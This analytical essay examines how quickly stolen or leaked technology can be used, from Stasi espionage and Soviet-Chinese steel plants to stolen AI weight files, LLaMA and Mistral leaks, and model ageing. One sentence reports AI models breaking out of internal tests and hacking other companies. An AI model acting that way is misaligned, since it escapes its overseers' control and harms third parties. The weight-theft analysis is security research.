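Published research shows how long knowledge takes to spread when nobody is hiding it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2004) measured this with citations, using about 2.4 million scientific papers from 110 American universities and about 240,000 from the 200 American firms that did the most research, all from 1981 to 1999.

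For each pair of years, they divided the number of citations by the number there would have been if every later paper had cited every earlier one. They then fitted a curve in which the chance of a citation after L years is proportional to

exp(−β₁L) · [1 − exp(−β₂L)]

The term in square brackets rises as more people learn about a paper, and the other term falls as the paper dates. With the values Adams and his co-authors found, the curve peaks after about 1/β₁ years. The peak came after about 3.5 years, whether firms were citing other firms' papers or universities'. Earlier researchers applied the same method to American patents and found a peak at about five years. Adams and his co-authors concluded that science spreads about 30 per cent faster than industrial technology.

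The speed also varied by field and industry. Among universities, physics papers peaked after 1.75 years and computer science papers after 4.25, the slowest of any field. The data covered only journals, though, and computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. Among firms, science spread quickly to electrical equipment and communications companies and more slowly to makers of metals and machinery.

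The gap between Mansfield's one year and the 3.5-year citation peak doesn't necessarily mean that secrets travel faster than published papers. A citation lag starts when the paper is already public, and it includes the time a reader needs to do new research, write it up and publish it. Firms' citations of their own papers peaked at about 1.8 years, even though they had access to the work from the start, so perhaps half of the 3.5 years is just the time it takes to produce another paper. Patent citations are even harder to interpret, because examiners and lawyers often suggest them, so the inventor may never have read the earlier patent.

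Citation lags are closer to imitation times than to leak times, since both include the work of doing something with the knowledge.

### What East Germany gained from stealing

The best evidence on stolen technology comes from the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. Western countries restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc, and East Germany responded with a large industrial espionage programme. By the end of 1988, the Stasi's foreign intelligence service had about 260 full-time staff working on science and technology, in addition to its informants in the West.

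The service logged everything it received in a database called SIRA, which survived the collapse of East Germany only by luck. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, analysed its 189,725 scientific and technical items, which 2,968 informants supplied between 1968 and 1989. Half the informants sent four items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington sent 5,344. About two-thirds of the items the economists could match to an industry concerned computers and electronics.

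Stasi staff had tagged each item with keywords, such as "Optics" or "IBM", which Glitz and Meyersson used to sort the items into 16 industries. They then tested whether industries that had received more stolen information over three years caught up faster with West Germany in the next three. They measured catching up by total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital, and controlled for patenting in both countries and how far behind each industry already was.

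Industries that received more information caught up faster. An increase of one standard deviation, or 1.4 items per million euros of output, reduced the productivity gap by about 7 percentage points over the next three years.

The Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were going to catch up anyway. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson made one estimate using only the information they would expect from informants who were already active in 1970, before the Stasi could have reacted to later events. They made another using the drop in information when productive informants stopped reporting, often because they had lost their jobs or retired. Both methods gave larger effects than the original one. Glitz and Meyersson also checked whether the same industries in 18 other developed countries had caught up with West Germany, which would have suggested a cause other than spying. Taken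 together, those countries showed no such effect.

The total benefit is less certain. Glitz and Meyersson estimated in a 2017 working paper that, without espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been about 6 per cent lower in 1989. In the final version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), they raised the estimate to 13.3 per cent. Even with the larger benefit, East Germany remained far behind. The working paper puts its industry at about 35 per cent as productive as West Germany's in 1989, and the larger estimate implies that this would have been about 30 per cent without espionage.

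### Why did the gap stay so large?

Most of what the Stasi collected seems to have been of little use. Its staff judged only 2.8 per cent of the items they assessed to be "very valuable", and Glitz and Meyersson found that these had by far the largest effect. But items with low ratings also seemed to help, while those with middling ratings did not, so the ratings can't have been very reliable.

East German industries also differed in how well they could use stolen information. The estimated effect was about 12 times as large in the industries closest to West German productivity as in those furthest behind, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. Engineers already working near the West German level presumably could understand stolen documents and had the equipment to make what they described.

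Electronics technology advanced faster than East Germany could copy it. By 1970 its engineers had acquired and taken apart more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 the state company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, a state optics company, placed an order with the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. The first material arrived in May 1988, and a sample chip followed in June. Even so, West Germany's electronics industry went from 4.8 times as productive as East Germany's in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, West Germany's industry would have been 6.6 times as productive.

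Stealing also seems to have discouraged East Germany from doing its own research, since industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis argued that the programme ultimately failed for this reason, and because spies' secrecy conflicted with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson agree that it crowded out research but think it succeeded overall. Their view is more convincing because their estimate of the benefit already allows for the lost patents. But patents are a crude measure of research, and Glitz and Meyersson lacked good enough data on costs for a full comparison.

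The Western embargo is a weaker explanation than it seems. East Germany imported much less than West Germany relative to its output, so its factories probably lacked equipment they needed to use the stolen designs. If that had been the main obstacle, espionage should have worked better in industries that could import more, but Glitz and Meyersson found no clear difference.

### The losses that firms don't report

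If Mansfield had surveyed West German firms in 1985, they could have told him about engineers who had left for competitors and rivals who had bought their products, but not about most of the Stasi's informants. Many of these informants were mid-ranking engineers at companies such as AEG-Telefunken and Texas Instruments, and the authorities exposed very few of those who spied on industry. Secrets may therefore have first escaped sooner than the surveys suggest at companies that interested a foreign intelligence service.

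Secrets that nobody tries to steal skew the average in the opposite direction, making secrecy look more effective than it is for a technology that a government badly wants. The Stasi took requests from East German companies, which asked for what they needed most, and it collected far more on computers than on furniture or leather. A furniture maker's secrets might have lasted for decades without any security.

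A better estimate would count how often a capable thief tried to get a particular secret and failed. SIRA lists only what arrived, so it can't provide this count by itself. But the companies' orders were numbered, and the one for the memory chip was Carl Zeiss Jena's 86th for delivery in 1987. If enough of the orders survive, a historian could match them with the deliveries and calculate what share the Stasi never filled.

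## Do machines and blueprints work without the people who know them?

Machines and blueprints can work without the people who know them, but they usually work less well, and the benefit tends to fade. In China, steel plants that received Soviet machines without Soviet training produced 12 per cent more after seven years but had lost that advantage after about 20. For plants that also received training, the advantage kept growing for 40 years. In most leaks, the object, the documents and the people moved together, as when A. Q. Khan left the Netherlands with centrifuge designs that he understood. The evidence therefore has to come from the few cases in which they were separated.

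### Who got the TEA laser to work?

The TEA laser is a good test because it either fired or didn't, and the Canadians stopped keeping it secret in 1970. In Britain, Collins studied a defence laboratory, another government laboratory and five university departments. He traced the 12 main transfers of information by which British and North American laboratories learned to build the laser. Four involved someone moving for a long period, for example on a visiting fellowship or a student placement. Most of the others grew out of earlier exchanges or friendships. One began because a physicist had been best man at the wedding of someone who worked elsewhere in the source laboratory.

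People couldn't teach others to build the laser unless they had built one themselves. Every laboratory that taught another already had a working laser, and Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one.

Written accounts failed partly because their authors held things back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always proves you have done something but never enables anyone else to do it. Scientists also held back with visitors, answering their questions truthfully but volunteering nothing.

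The builders also didn't know which details mattered. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be extremely accurate. One British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to machine. Another filed them roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both worked well. Collins estimated that the British would have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

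Many people who had seen a working laser still failed in their first attempt to build one, and had to go back or telephone. One British group made what looked like an exact copy of a successful laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up. The experts were sometimes nearly as puzzled. One had four theories of how the laser worked, which all contradicted each other.

Collins found the laboratories by asking each one who else was building the laser, a method that could have missed anyone working alone from journals. He also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in Britain, checked grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work, and found no one like that. His sample is still small, and he chose a new device that was hard to build. By 1974 a much better article had appeared, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory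 that decided to follow it first telephoned the authors to check the measurements, and changed the electrode material after the call.

### Soviet machines in Chinese steel plants

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build 156 industrial projects, of which 139 went ahead. Each was meant to copy existing Soviet factories. The Soviets would supply machinery and blueprints and send experts for about three years to train Chinese engineers, supervisors and technicians.

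Much of this arrived late or not at all. Fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment. The experts first had to learn to use machines that were new even in the Soviet Union, and their interpreters took longer than expected to learn Chinese. In July 1960, after a quarrel between the two governments, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped sending machines.

In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) used this interruption to compare 304 steel plants. When the aid stopped, 98 plants had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither and kept using older Chinese equipment. The plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, all meant to copy the same blast-furnace plant in Volgograd, show how arbitrary the differences could be. Baotou got its furnace and training, while Tangshan got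 its furnace but the experts had to go home before reaching the plant. A fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan.

A visitor named Clark saw plants in Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan in the early 1960s. The Baotou plant was making high-quality steel. The Tangshan plant was modern and impressive, but its workers were copying Soviet designs "without thinking", many of its products had flaws, and it produced an enormous amount of scrap. The Taiyuan plant looked new from a distance but was full of equipment from the 1930s.

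Across the whole sample, plants with only Soviet machines produced no more steel for the first two years than plants with neither machines nor training. By the seventh year they were producing 12 per cent more, but this advantage then shrank and was too small to detect after 20 years. Plants with both machines and training were producing 7.9 per cent more than plants with machines alone within two years, 19.1 per cent more after 20 years and 48.7 per cent more after 40. Productivity followed much the same pattern, so the trained plants weren't simply using more workers or coke.

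Some of the training helped by improving daily habits. Soviet experts taught plant staff to sample molten metal regularly, which cut the time it took to find its chemical composition from 50 minutes to two. Staff could then correct a batch while making it, instead of finding out afterwards that it was scrap. Staff also learned to maintain machines before they broke down.

The longer-lasting benefit was that trained plants could replace the Soviet machines. By the late 1960s a new steel-casting method had made the Soviet equipment obsolete, and China was largely cut off from foreign suppliers. Trained plants were much more likely to adopt the new method 10 to 20 years after the transfer. Plants with machines alone were no more likely to adopt it than plants that had received nothing. This explains why the two groups kept diverging long after the Soviet experts had left.

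The comparison is convincing because the three groups had similar output, staff and growth before the transfers, and the government didn't give any one group more raw materials or loans afterwards. Chinese statistics from this period are somewhat suspect, but customers could check how much steel they had received. Giorcelli and Li also found the same pattern in separate records of which technologies the plants adopted.

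It is less clear what kind of knowledge the Soviet experts passed on. Their courses included mathematics, physics, chemistry and statistics, so the trained plants gained knowledge found in textbooks as well as tacit knowledge. In 1957 fewer than 35 per cent of the engineers and technical staff in Chinese factories had studied beyond technical middle school, and better-educated engineers might have managed with the machines and textbooks alone. No group of plants received training without new machines, so the study can't show what the experts would have achieved with old equipment.

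### Three billion pages from Germany

The Allies who occupied Germany in 1945 had far more access than industrial spies usually get. They could walk into a factory, question its staff and copy its files. The American programme screened about 3 billion pages and selected tens of millions for processing into reports, according to a summary by the historian Douglas O'Reagan. The British sent far more people. O'Reagan's *British Postwar Scientific Exploitation, Intellectual Property Law, and Tacit Knowledge* cites an official report from the end of 1946 that put the number of British investigators at 10,000, compared with about 600 Americans.

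Britain at first wanted written reports, because everyone in an industry could read them. It put competitors in the same team so that nobody could hide a good discovery, and sent copies of the reports to public libraries in industrial cities. The Soviet embassy is estimated to have spent more than $400,000 a year on the British and American reports.

Many of the manufacturers were disappointed. By October 1946 the Board of Trade had concluded that the reports were "quite insufficient" for a new user to set up and run a German process. The textile and chemical company Courtaulds had already sent a team to a Dormagen plant owned by IG Farben, the German chemical giant. Courtaulds asked to go back because only the Dormagen technicians could supply the information it needed to build a new factory. The Association of British Chemical Manufacturers complained that its members hadn't gone to all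 this trouble to produce "a row of reports on the shelf", and that much of the know-how could not be put into words.

From July 1946 the British put less effort into reports and more into long factory visits and hiring Germans. Officials disliked this because a technician mainly helps the company that employs him, and because they had hoped to share everything with the Americans, which is much easier with a report than with a person.

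The disappointment could also have a cause other than tacit knowledge. O'Reagan (2014), in *Science, Technology, and Know-How*, argues that German technology was often no better than what the Allies already had. The trade magazine *American Machinist* thought that fewer than one in ten of the American reports contained anything useful to American industry. An automotive investigator came home disappointed in what the Germans had achieved, and the *Christian Science Monitor* concluded from a series of engineers' meetings that Americans could stop feeling inferior. One British unit that processed captured documents estimated that perhaps 5 per cent were of real value to industry. That figure is consistent both with documents leaving out the essential skill and with Germany having little worth copying.

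The Courtaulds request is better evidence for tacit knowledge, because the company had seen the process, wanted to use it and still needed the technicians. Even so, companies had a selfish reason to prefer visits, because whatever their own engineers learned at Dormagen wouldn't end up in a library where competitors could read it.

The documents were most popular with people who already knew the field. American chemical journals printed German processes in detail and listed new reports in every issue, and staff at companies such as Dow Chemical wrote some of the articles. An experienced chemical engineer could presumably fill in much of what a report left out. This fits the evidence from East Germany, where stolen information helped most in the industries closest to the West German level.

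Historians still disagree about how much the Allies gained. John Gimbel thought a Soviet estimate of $10 billion for what America and Britain took was probably about right. O'Reagan objects that the cost of the original research is a poor measure, since a copied document is worth nothing until someone understands it and uses it. Robert Oppenheimer said in 1948 that the best way to send information was to "wrap it up in a person". Hiring people does seem to have worked better, at least in some fields. The National Interest's *Did Nazi Germany's Technology Turn America Into a Military Superpower?*, a review of O'Reagan's later book, says the United States benefited from the expertise of German rocket scientists and engineers and learned a lot from the German jet engine industry.

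### What does a willing transfer cost?

A company that sets up its own technology in a foreign factory has good reason to explain it properly, so the cost of the transfer gives some idea of how much work is needed even without secrecy. In *Technology transfer by multinational firms* (1977), the economist David Teece measured this cost as the value of the resources needed to transfer a manufacturing technology successfully. He included the cost of explaining the technology, adapting the design, training staff and fixing problems when production started, but left out royalties.

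Across 26 projects, these costs averaged 19 per cent of total project cost. They ranged from 2 per cent, where moving the technology was almost as simple as buying the equipment, to 59 per cent, where teaching and troubleshooting cost more than everything else combined. Transfers tended to be cheaper when the company had already set up the same technology elsewhere, probably because it had learned what staff at a new factory needed to know.

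A thief has to solve the same problems without the owner's help, so Teece's figures are probably a lower limit on what a thief would spend. His figures also show that the cost of using a blueprint can differ 30-fold between projects, which suggests that a general rule about blueprints wouldn't be very useful.

### Technical books in Japanese

Japan provides the best evidence that written knowledge can matter a great deal. After 1868, its new government set out to industrialise and had a vast amount of Western technical knowledge translated into Japanese. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) tested whether countries needed technical knowledge in their own language to absorb the technologies of the first Industrial Revolution, such as mechanised textile production.

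Juhász and colleagues found that countries and colonies with access to codified technical knowledge came to specialise more in the industries that could use it, while other regions did not. This could be because wealthier or better-governed countries both published more technical books and industrialised faster, so Japan's sudden burst of translation is especially useful evidence. In Japan, they found that the pattern emerged only after the government had codified the knowledge. An earlier version of the paper found that productivity grew faster in the Japanese industries that could benefit from Western knowledge, but only once Japan had as much codified technical knowledge as Germany had in 1870.

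The study shows that Japan's industries took off only after the translated books arrived, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only people can transfer a technique. But Japan also hired foreign engineers and instructors, sent students abroad and bought British textile machines, which had been legal to export since 1843. The study therefore doesn't show that the books would have been enough on their own.

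The technologies were also old by then. Engineers had been improving water frames and power looms for roughly a century, which gave them plenty of time to write down what used to be workshop skill. The British laboratories, by contrast, were trying to build a laser that had been public for about 18 months. Age probably explains much of the difference between the two cases.

### The bomber that Stalin had copied

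The Soviet copy of the American B-29 shows how far a determined state can get with only the machine itself. In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union wasn't yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. The first of the three landed at the end of July, less than two months after the B-29's first combat mission in June.

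In 1945 Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 bomber. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, used another for test flights and kept the third as a reference. They had no help from Boeing's engineers and didn't have a set of Boeing's drawings. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, about three years after the B-29's first mission, and Soviet factories built about 850 of them.

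Even with the aircraft to study, his team still had to solve some problems themselves. American sheet aluminium was sized in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet in millimetres, so for each panel the engineers had to choose between a slightly thicker sheet, which added weight, and a thinner one, which might be too weak. They also used a Soviet engine and Soviet guns.

Tupolev could do this because the Soviet aircraft industry was already good, partly from building American Wright engines and the Douglas DC-3 airliner under licence in the 1930s. His engineers already had most of the tacit knowledge they needed to make large metal aircraft, and they had the B-29 as a design to copy. Hague, by contrast, had a complete spinning mule in Philadelphia but couldn't put it together.

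The copy didn't let the Soviets catch up. When the Tu-4 first flew, the Americans were already testing the much larger B-36, and their first B-47 jet bomber flew that December.

### Are jet engines too complex to copy?

The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy since the late nineteenth century because they are now vastly more complex. More parts have to work together under more extreme conditions, and small mistakes can ruin the whole system. In their view, this outweighs the help that copiers get from global trade, better communications and hacking.

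One study compared Germany's response to British battleships before the First World War with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. HMS *Dreadnought*, which made every other battleship look out of date, entered service in December 1906. Germany had a comparable ship, the *Nassau*, in October 1909, although it lacked *Dreadnought*'s steam turbines. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in about 2017, with Russian engines at first.

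Germany in 1906 was already one of the world's leading industrial countries, while China in the 1990s was still far behind the United States. China's slower progress could therefore be due to the weapon, the starting point or both.

Jet engines allow a closer comparison, because countries have been copying them since the 1940s. In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell its Nene engine to the Soviet Union, which was producing its own version by about 1948. China began developing the WS-10, an engine for modern fighters, in the 1980s but didn't get it into regular service until about 2010, even though it had been buying Russian fighters with similar engines since the early 1990s.

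A modern jet engine is hard to copy because taking it apart doesn't reveal how to make it. The turbine blades sit in gas hotter than their metal's melting point, and they survive because they have tiny cooling channels and, in the best engines, are each grown as a single crystal. An engineer can measure a blade and analyse its alloy without learning how to cast thousands of blades with hardly any defects. Chinese intelligence seems to have understood this. In 2021 an American court convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aviation secrets. He had arranged for a GE Aviation engineer to give a talk in China.

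China was slow to reproduce another Rolls-Royce engine, the Spey, even with the company's help. It bought a licence in 1975, along with drawings and technical assistance, and had assembled some engines by about 1980. But it didn't produce a fully Chinese version until the early 2000s, partly because the government lost interest and partly because Chinese industry couldn't yet make all the materials.

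The case that China can't catch up has weakened since 2019. New J-20s had Chinese engines by about 2021, and in 2023 the aircraft began flying with the more powerful WS-15. China still struggles with airliner engines, which have to run for many thousands of hours between overhauls. Its C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from CFM International, a joint venture between GE and France's Safran. When the United States suspended exports of those engines for several weeks in 2025, China had no certified replacement.

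Complexity therefore seems to have increased the time needed to copy a fighter engine from a few years to a few decades. There are too few cases for a precise estimate, and the Soviet Union in 1946 was closer to the British level than China was to the American level in the 1980s. Gilli and Gilli were right about the delay, but it lasted 30 years and wasn't permanent.

### When is the object enough?

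An object is most useful to a stranger when it runs without adjustment. One British laboratory failed to build a TEA laser, so it bought one from a Canadian manufacturer and avoided the trouble with electrodes and capacitors. Early lasers would have been far less useful to a thief, because some of the larger ones worked perhaps one day in five, even for the people who had built them. Blast furnaces are somewhere in between. The untrained Chinese plants could run theirs, but they took more than two years to get any extra steel from them and wasted more of what they made.

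The user also has to be content with the object itself, because making more of them, or a better one, requires knowing how to make it. The Soviet air force could have flown its three B-29s with some practice, but building hundreds more took a whole industry. Plants with only Soviet machines did reasonably well until the machines became obsolete, and then did not know how to replace them. The stolen sourdough starter solves only half of this problem, because the thief can grow more of it but can't breed a better one.

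Finally, the user must be able to get the inputs that the object needs. Tupolev could adapt the B-29 to Soviet aluminium because the sheets differed in thickness by only a fraction of a millimetre. China had the drawings for the Spey engine and people to explain them, but its factories couldn't make an alloy that the engine needed.

Strength in one of these conditions can partly make up for weakness in another. Excellent engineers can adjust an unreliable machine or find a substitute for a missing part, so an object that is useless in one country may be enough in another.

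## Can a stolen weight file be used without its makers?

A thief who has a model's weights and enough suitable hardware can probably run the model within days or weeks, without help from the people who trained it. That makes a weight file much easier to use than most stolen machines. But the file doesn't include the training data or the training recipe, so the thief can't easily build the next model, and the stolen one falls clearly behind the best within about two to five months. However, recent models can do some AI research, so the file carries part of its makers' skill.

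### A weight file and a spinning mule

Joseph Hague's imported spinning mule was useless in Philadelphia in the 1780s because nobody there could assemble it. Someone who stole a weight file would face few such obstacles to using it.

| | Spinning mule | Weight file |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Materials and a skilled builder's time | Storage space and a few hours of copying |
| Loss to the owner | The owner has one machine fewer | None, and the owner may not notice |
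| Adjustment | A mechanic has to assemble and tune it | Little, if the user also has the model's code |
| Wear | Parts break and need replacing | None, though the chips that run it wear out |
| Making more | Needs a machine builder | Anyone can make perfect copies |
| Making a better one | Needs a machine designer | Needs data, a recipe, computing power and skilled staff |

Ease of copying matters most for controls. British exporters had to smuggle each machine separately, so the ban could raise the price of every one. A weight file has to get out only once, and after that another copy costs almost nothing.

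A spinning mule was also a complete machine, whereas a weight file does nothing until someone loads it onto expensive chips. Those chips are the main thing a thief needs besides the file.

### How much hardware does Kimi K3 need?

Kimi K3 is a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has published the weights. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers in the file. Moonshot stores most of them in a format that uses four bits, or half a byte, for each number:

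file size ≈ 2.8 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

The real file is 1.56 terabytes, according to Yotta Labs (2026), a computing company. The format stores a scaling factor for every 32 numbers, which adds about 0.09 terabytes, and Moonshot presumably kept some parts of the model at higher precision. The file fits on a portable drive, and copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three and a half hours.

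To run K3 at a useful speed, a user has to hold the whole file in the memory of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. A large accelerator has 192 gigabytes of memory:

accelerators needed = 1,560 gigabytes ÷ 192 gigabytes ≈ 8.1

Nine accelerators could therefore be just enough to hold the weights. Yotta Labs recommends at least two terabytes of memory in total, because the model also needs space for the text it is processing. That takes 11 accelerators. They usually come eight to a server, so the user needs two servers. With older 80-gigabyte chips, the user would need 25 accelerators, or four servers.

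K3 needs less calculation than its size suggests. Most of its parameters are divided into 896 groups called experts, and the model uses only 16 experts for each token (a word or part of a word). In total, it uses 104 billion parameters per token, less than 4 per cent of all it has. This makes K3 faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the next token may use different experts.

Two servers running for a year supply 16 accelerator-years of computing. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited an estimate that OpenAI needed thousands of accelerator-years to train GPT-4, a much older model. Many organisations that could never have trained a model could therefore run it. But two servers run only one copy of K3, and a thief who wanted to serve millions of customers or run thousands of AI agents would need far more servers.

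### What else does the user need?

RAND listed only two things that an attacker needs besides the weights: the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, which determines how the weights fit together. RAND thought an attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

A thief with only the weight file could probably work out some parts of a model's design but not others. In K3's case, the sizes of the tables of numbers would reveal its 93 layers and 896 experts, but not every formula the model applies between one table and the next, and its model card lists several unusual components. The thief would have to guess those formulas and test the guesses. But the code that contains them is tiny compared with the weights, and many employees need it, so a thief who can reach the weights may well be able to take both.

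A stolen model would be harder to use than an open-weight one, because developers of open-weight models want other people to be able to run them. Moonshot published instructions with K3, and by the end of July 2026 an outsider had posted *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, a version converted to a different number format. A stolen model would come without instructions, and the laboratory's software might depend on chips the thief doesn't have. Experienced engineers could probably solve these problems in weeks, but there is no public case to check this against.

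### LLaMA and the Mistral leak

The best-known leak of weights involved LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta offered to approved researchers and government organisations. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that somebody posted a link to the files on 3 March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests. The link spread from 4chan, an anonymous message board. gHacks' *Brace for impact* shows that one user had the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, running the next day.

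On 12 March, someone got that version running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, with 4 gigabytes of memory (Willison, 2023, *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*). It was extremely slow, at about ten seconds per token. The model fitted in memory because people had worked out how to store it at four bits per number, which takes about 3.5 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters.

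LLaMA's weights leaked about a week after Meta began taking requests for them, and a working copy existed after eight days. Meta must have been using the model internally for somewhat longer, so both times would be longer if counted from its first use. By comparison, Slater took a year to rebuild the water frame from memory and spin yarn with it.

Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research practices despite the leak, and a few months later the company published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

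The French company Mistral lost a model in a similar way. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a set of files on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, according to Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance*. Within days, outsiders had tested the model and found that it matched or beat Mistral's best open-weight model on most tests, The Decoder reported.

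Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to VentureBeat. The file carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a leak but doesn't stop anyone from using the model. Mensch said Mistral had finished the main part of the training on the day it released another model, Mistral 7B (27 September 2023). The file first leaked about four months later.

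The person who leaked Mistral's model worked for an organisation that was allowed to have the file, and the same was probably true of LLaMA. Neither case is much evidence of how well a laboratory can protect weights it never gives to outsiders. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model among the most capable of its time. That count is generous, because OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after LLaMA leaked, and Mensch described the Mistral model as an old one.

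As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading laboratory's best weights. The known security failures were of other kinds. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, a programming tool that works with its models. In April, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, according to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, but there is no public sign that they copied its weights. That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic "escaped" in the sense that they broke out of internal tests and hacked other companies (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

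Someone may still have stolen such a file. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are well known because the leakers posted the models publicly. An intelligence service would keep its copy secret, and the laboratory might not notice the theft, just as most of the Stasi's victims did not.

### What the file leaves out

The weights contain little direct information about how the developer trained the model. Someone with the file can't read off which data the developer used, in what order, or which methods it tried and abandoned. RAND pointed out that reproducing a model independently requires computing power, data and better algorithms. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs for the stolen model but would have to pay to train the next one.

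The thief can still change the stolen model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. Fine-tuning can adapt the model to a particular job or remove its safety restrictions, and it costs far less than training from scratch.

A skilled enough user can go much further than that. Mensch said that Mistral made the leaked model by retraining the weights of Meta's Llama 2. The result was considerably better than Llama 2, and in one test it beat every model except GPT-4. But two of Mistral's founders had helped create LLaMA at Meta, so the company also had people who knew how to train such models. Buyers of William Cockerill's spinning machines, by comparison, got good machines without his workshop's ability to design new ones.

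Anthropic's behaviour suggests that much valuable knowledge is in neither its published work nor its models' answers. When the evaluation organisation METR examined the company's research in 2026, Anthropic made METR redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

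### How quickly does a stolen model age?

A stolen weight file doesn't wear out, but it falls behind as better models are released. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose a thief had stolen OpenAI's GPT-5 the day it was released in August 2025, when it had the highest score. Its gap to the best released model would have grown as follows. The scores up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI's table of record holders, and the last one comes from its newsletter of 11 November 2026.

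| Date | Best model | Score | Points ahead of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 3.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 5.1 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 8.6 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 11.7 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 12.5 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 24 |

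A point on this scale has no obvious meaning, and each score is uncertain by two or three points. By a stricter test, a stolen model is surpassed only when a newer model's range of plausible scores lies entirely above its own. That took about two months for GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, three and a half months for Gemini 3 Pro, and nearly four and a half for GPT-5.2 Pro. These times are measured from release, but laboratories use their best models internally first, so someone who stole a model before its release would have longer before it was surpassed.

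METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows the practical effect of a gap this size. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly gave some of them Claude Fable 5 and the others Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic was already using in February 2026. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A thief limited to a model about four months old would therefore have worked at a little over half the speed, at least on this task. The experiment was a small pilot with a clear numerical goal, so the difference could be much larger or smaller on other tasks.

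How much this ageing matters depends on what the thief wants. Gladstone's argument about textile machinery applies to a company that competes with the laboratory for customers, because last year's model is a serious disadvantage if rivals have this year's. A thief who needs only a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to find a certain kind of software flaw, can still use the file a year later, and it loses value only as defences improve. A two-month containment window would be long enough to matter against a competitor, but probably not against a thief who needs only that fixed capability.

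### Can a model carry its makers' skill?

Unlike a spinning mule, a language model can help people build another one. It can write training code, plan experiments and suggest why a training run failed, so a thief may get some of the laboratory's research skill along with the file. Oppenheimer advised wrapping information up in a person, and a model that did research well would come closer to that than anything else that can be copied onto a drive.

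METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this skill is already considerable. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an internal version of Epoch AI's index, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

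These numbers are less reliable than they look, because the increase falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers, and the reasons for crediting AI with most of the increase are redacted. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was still confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

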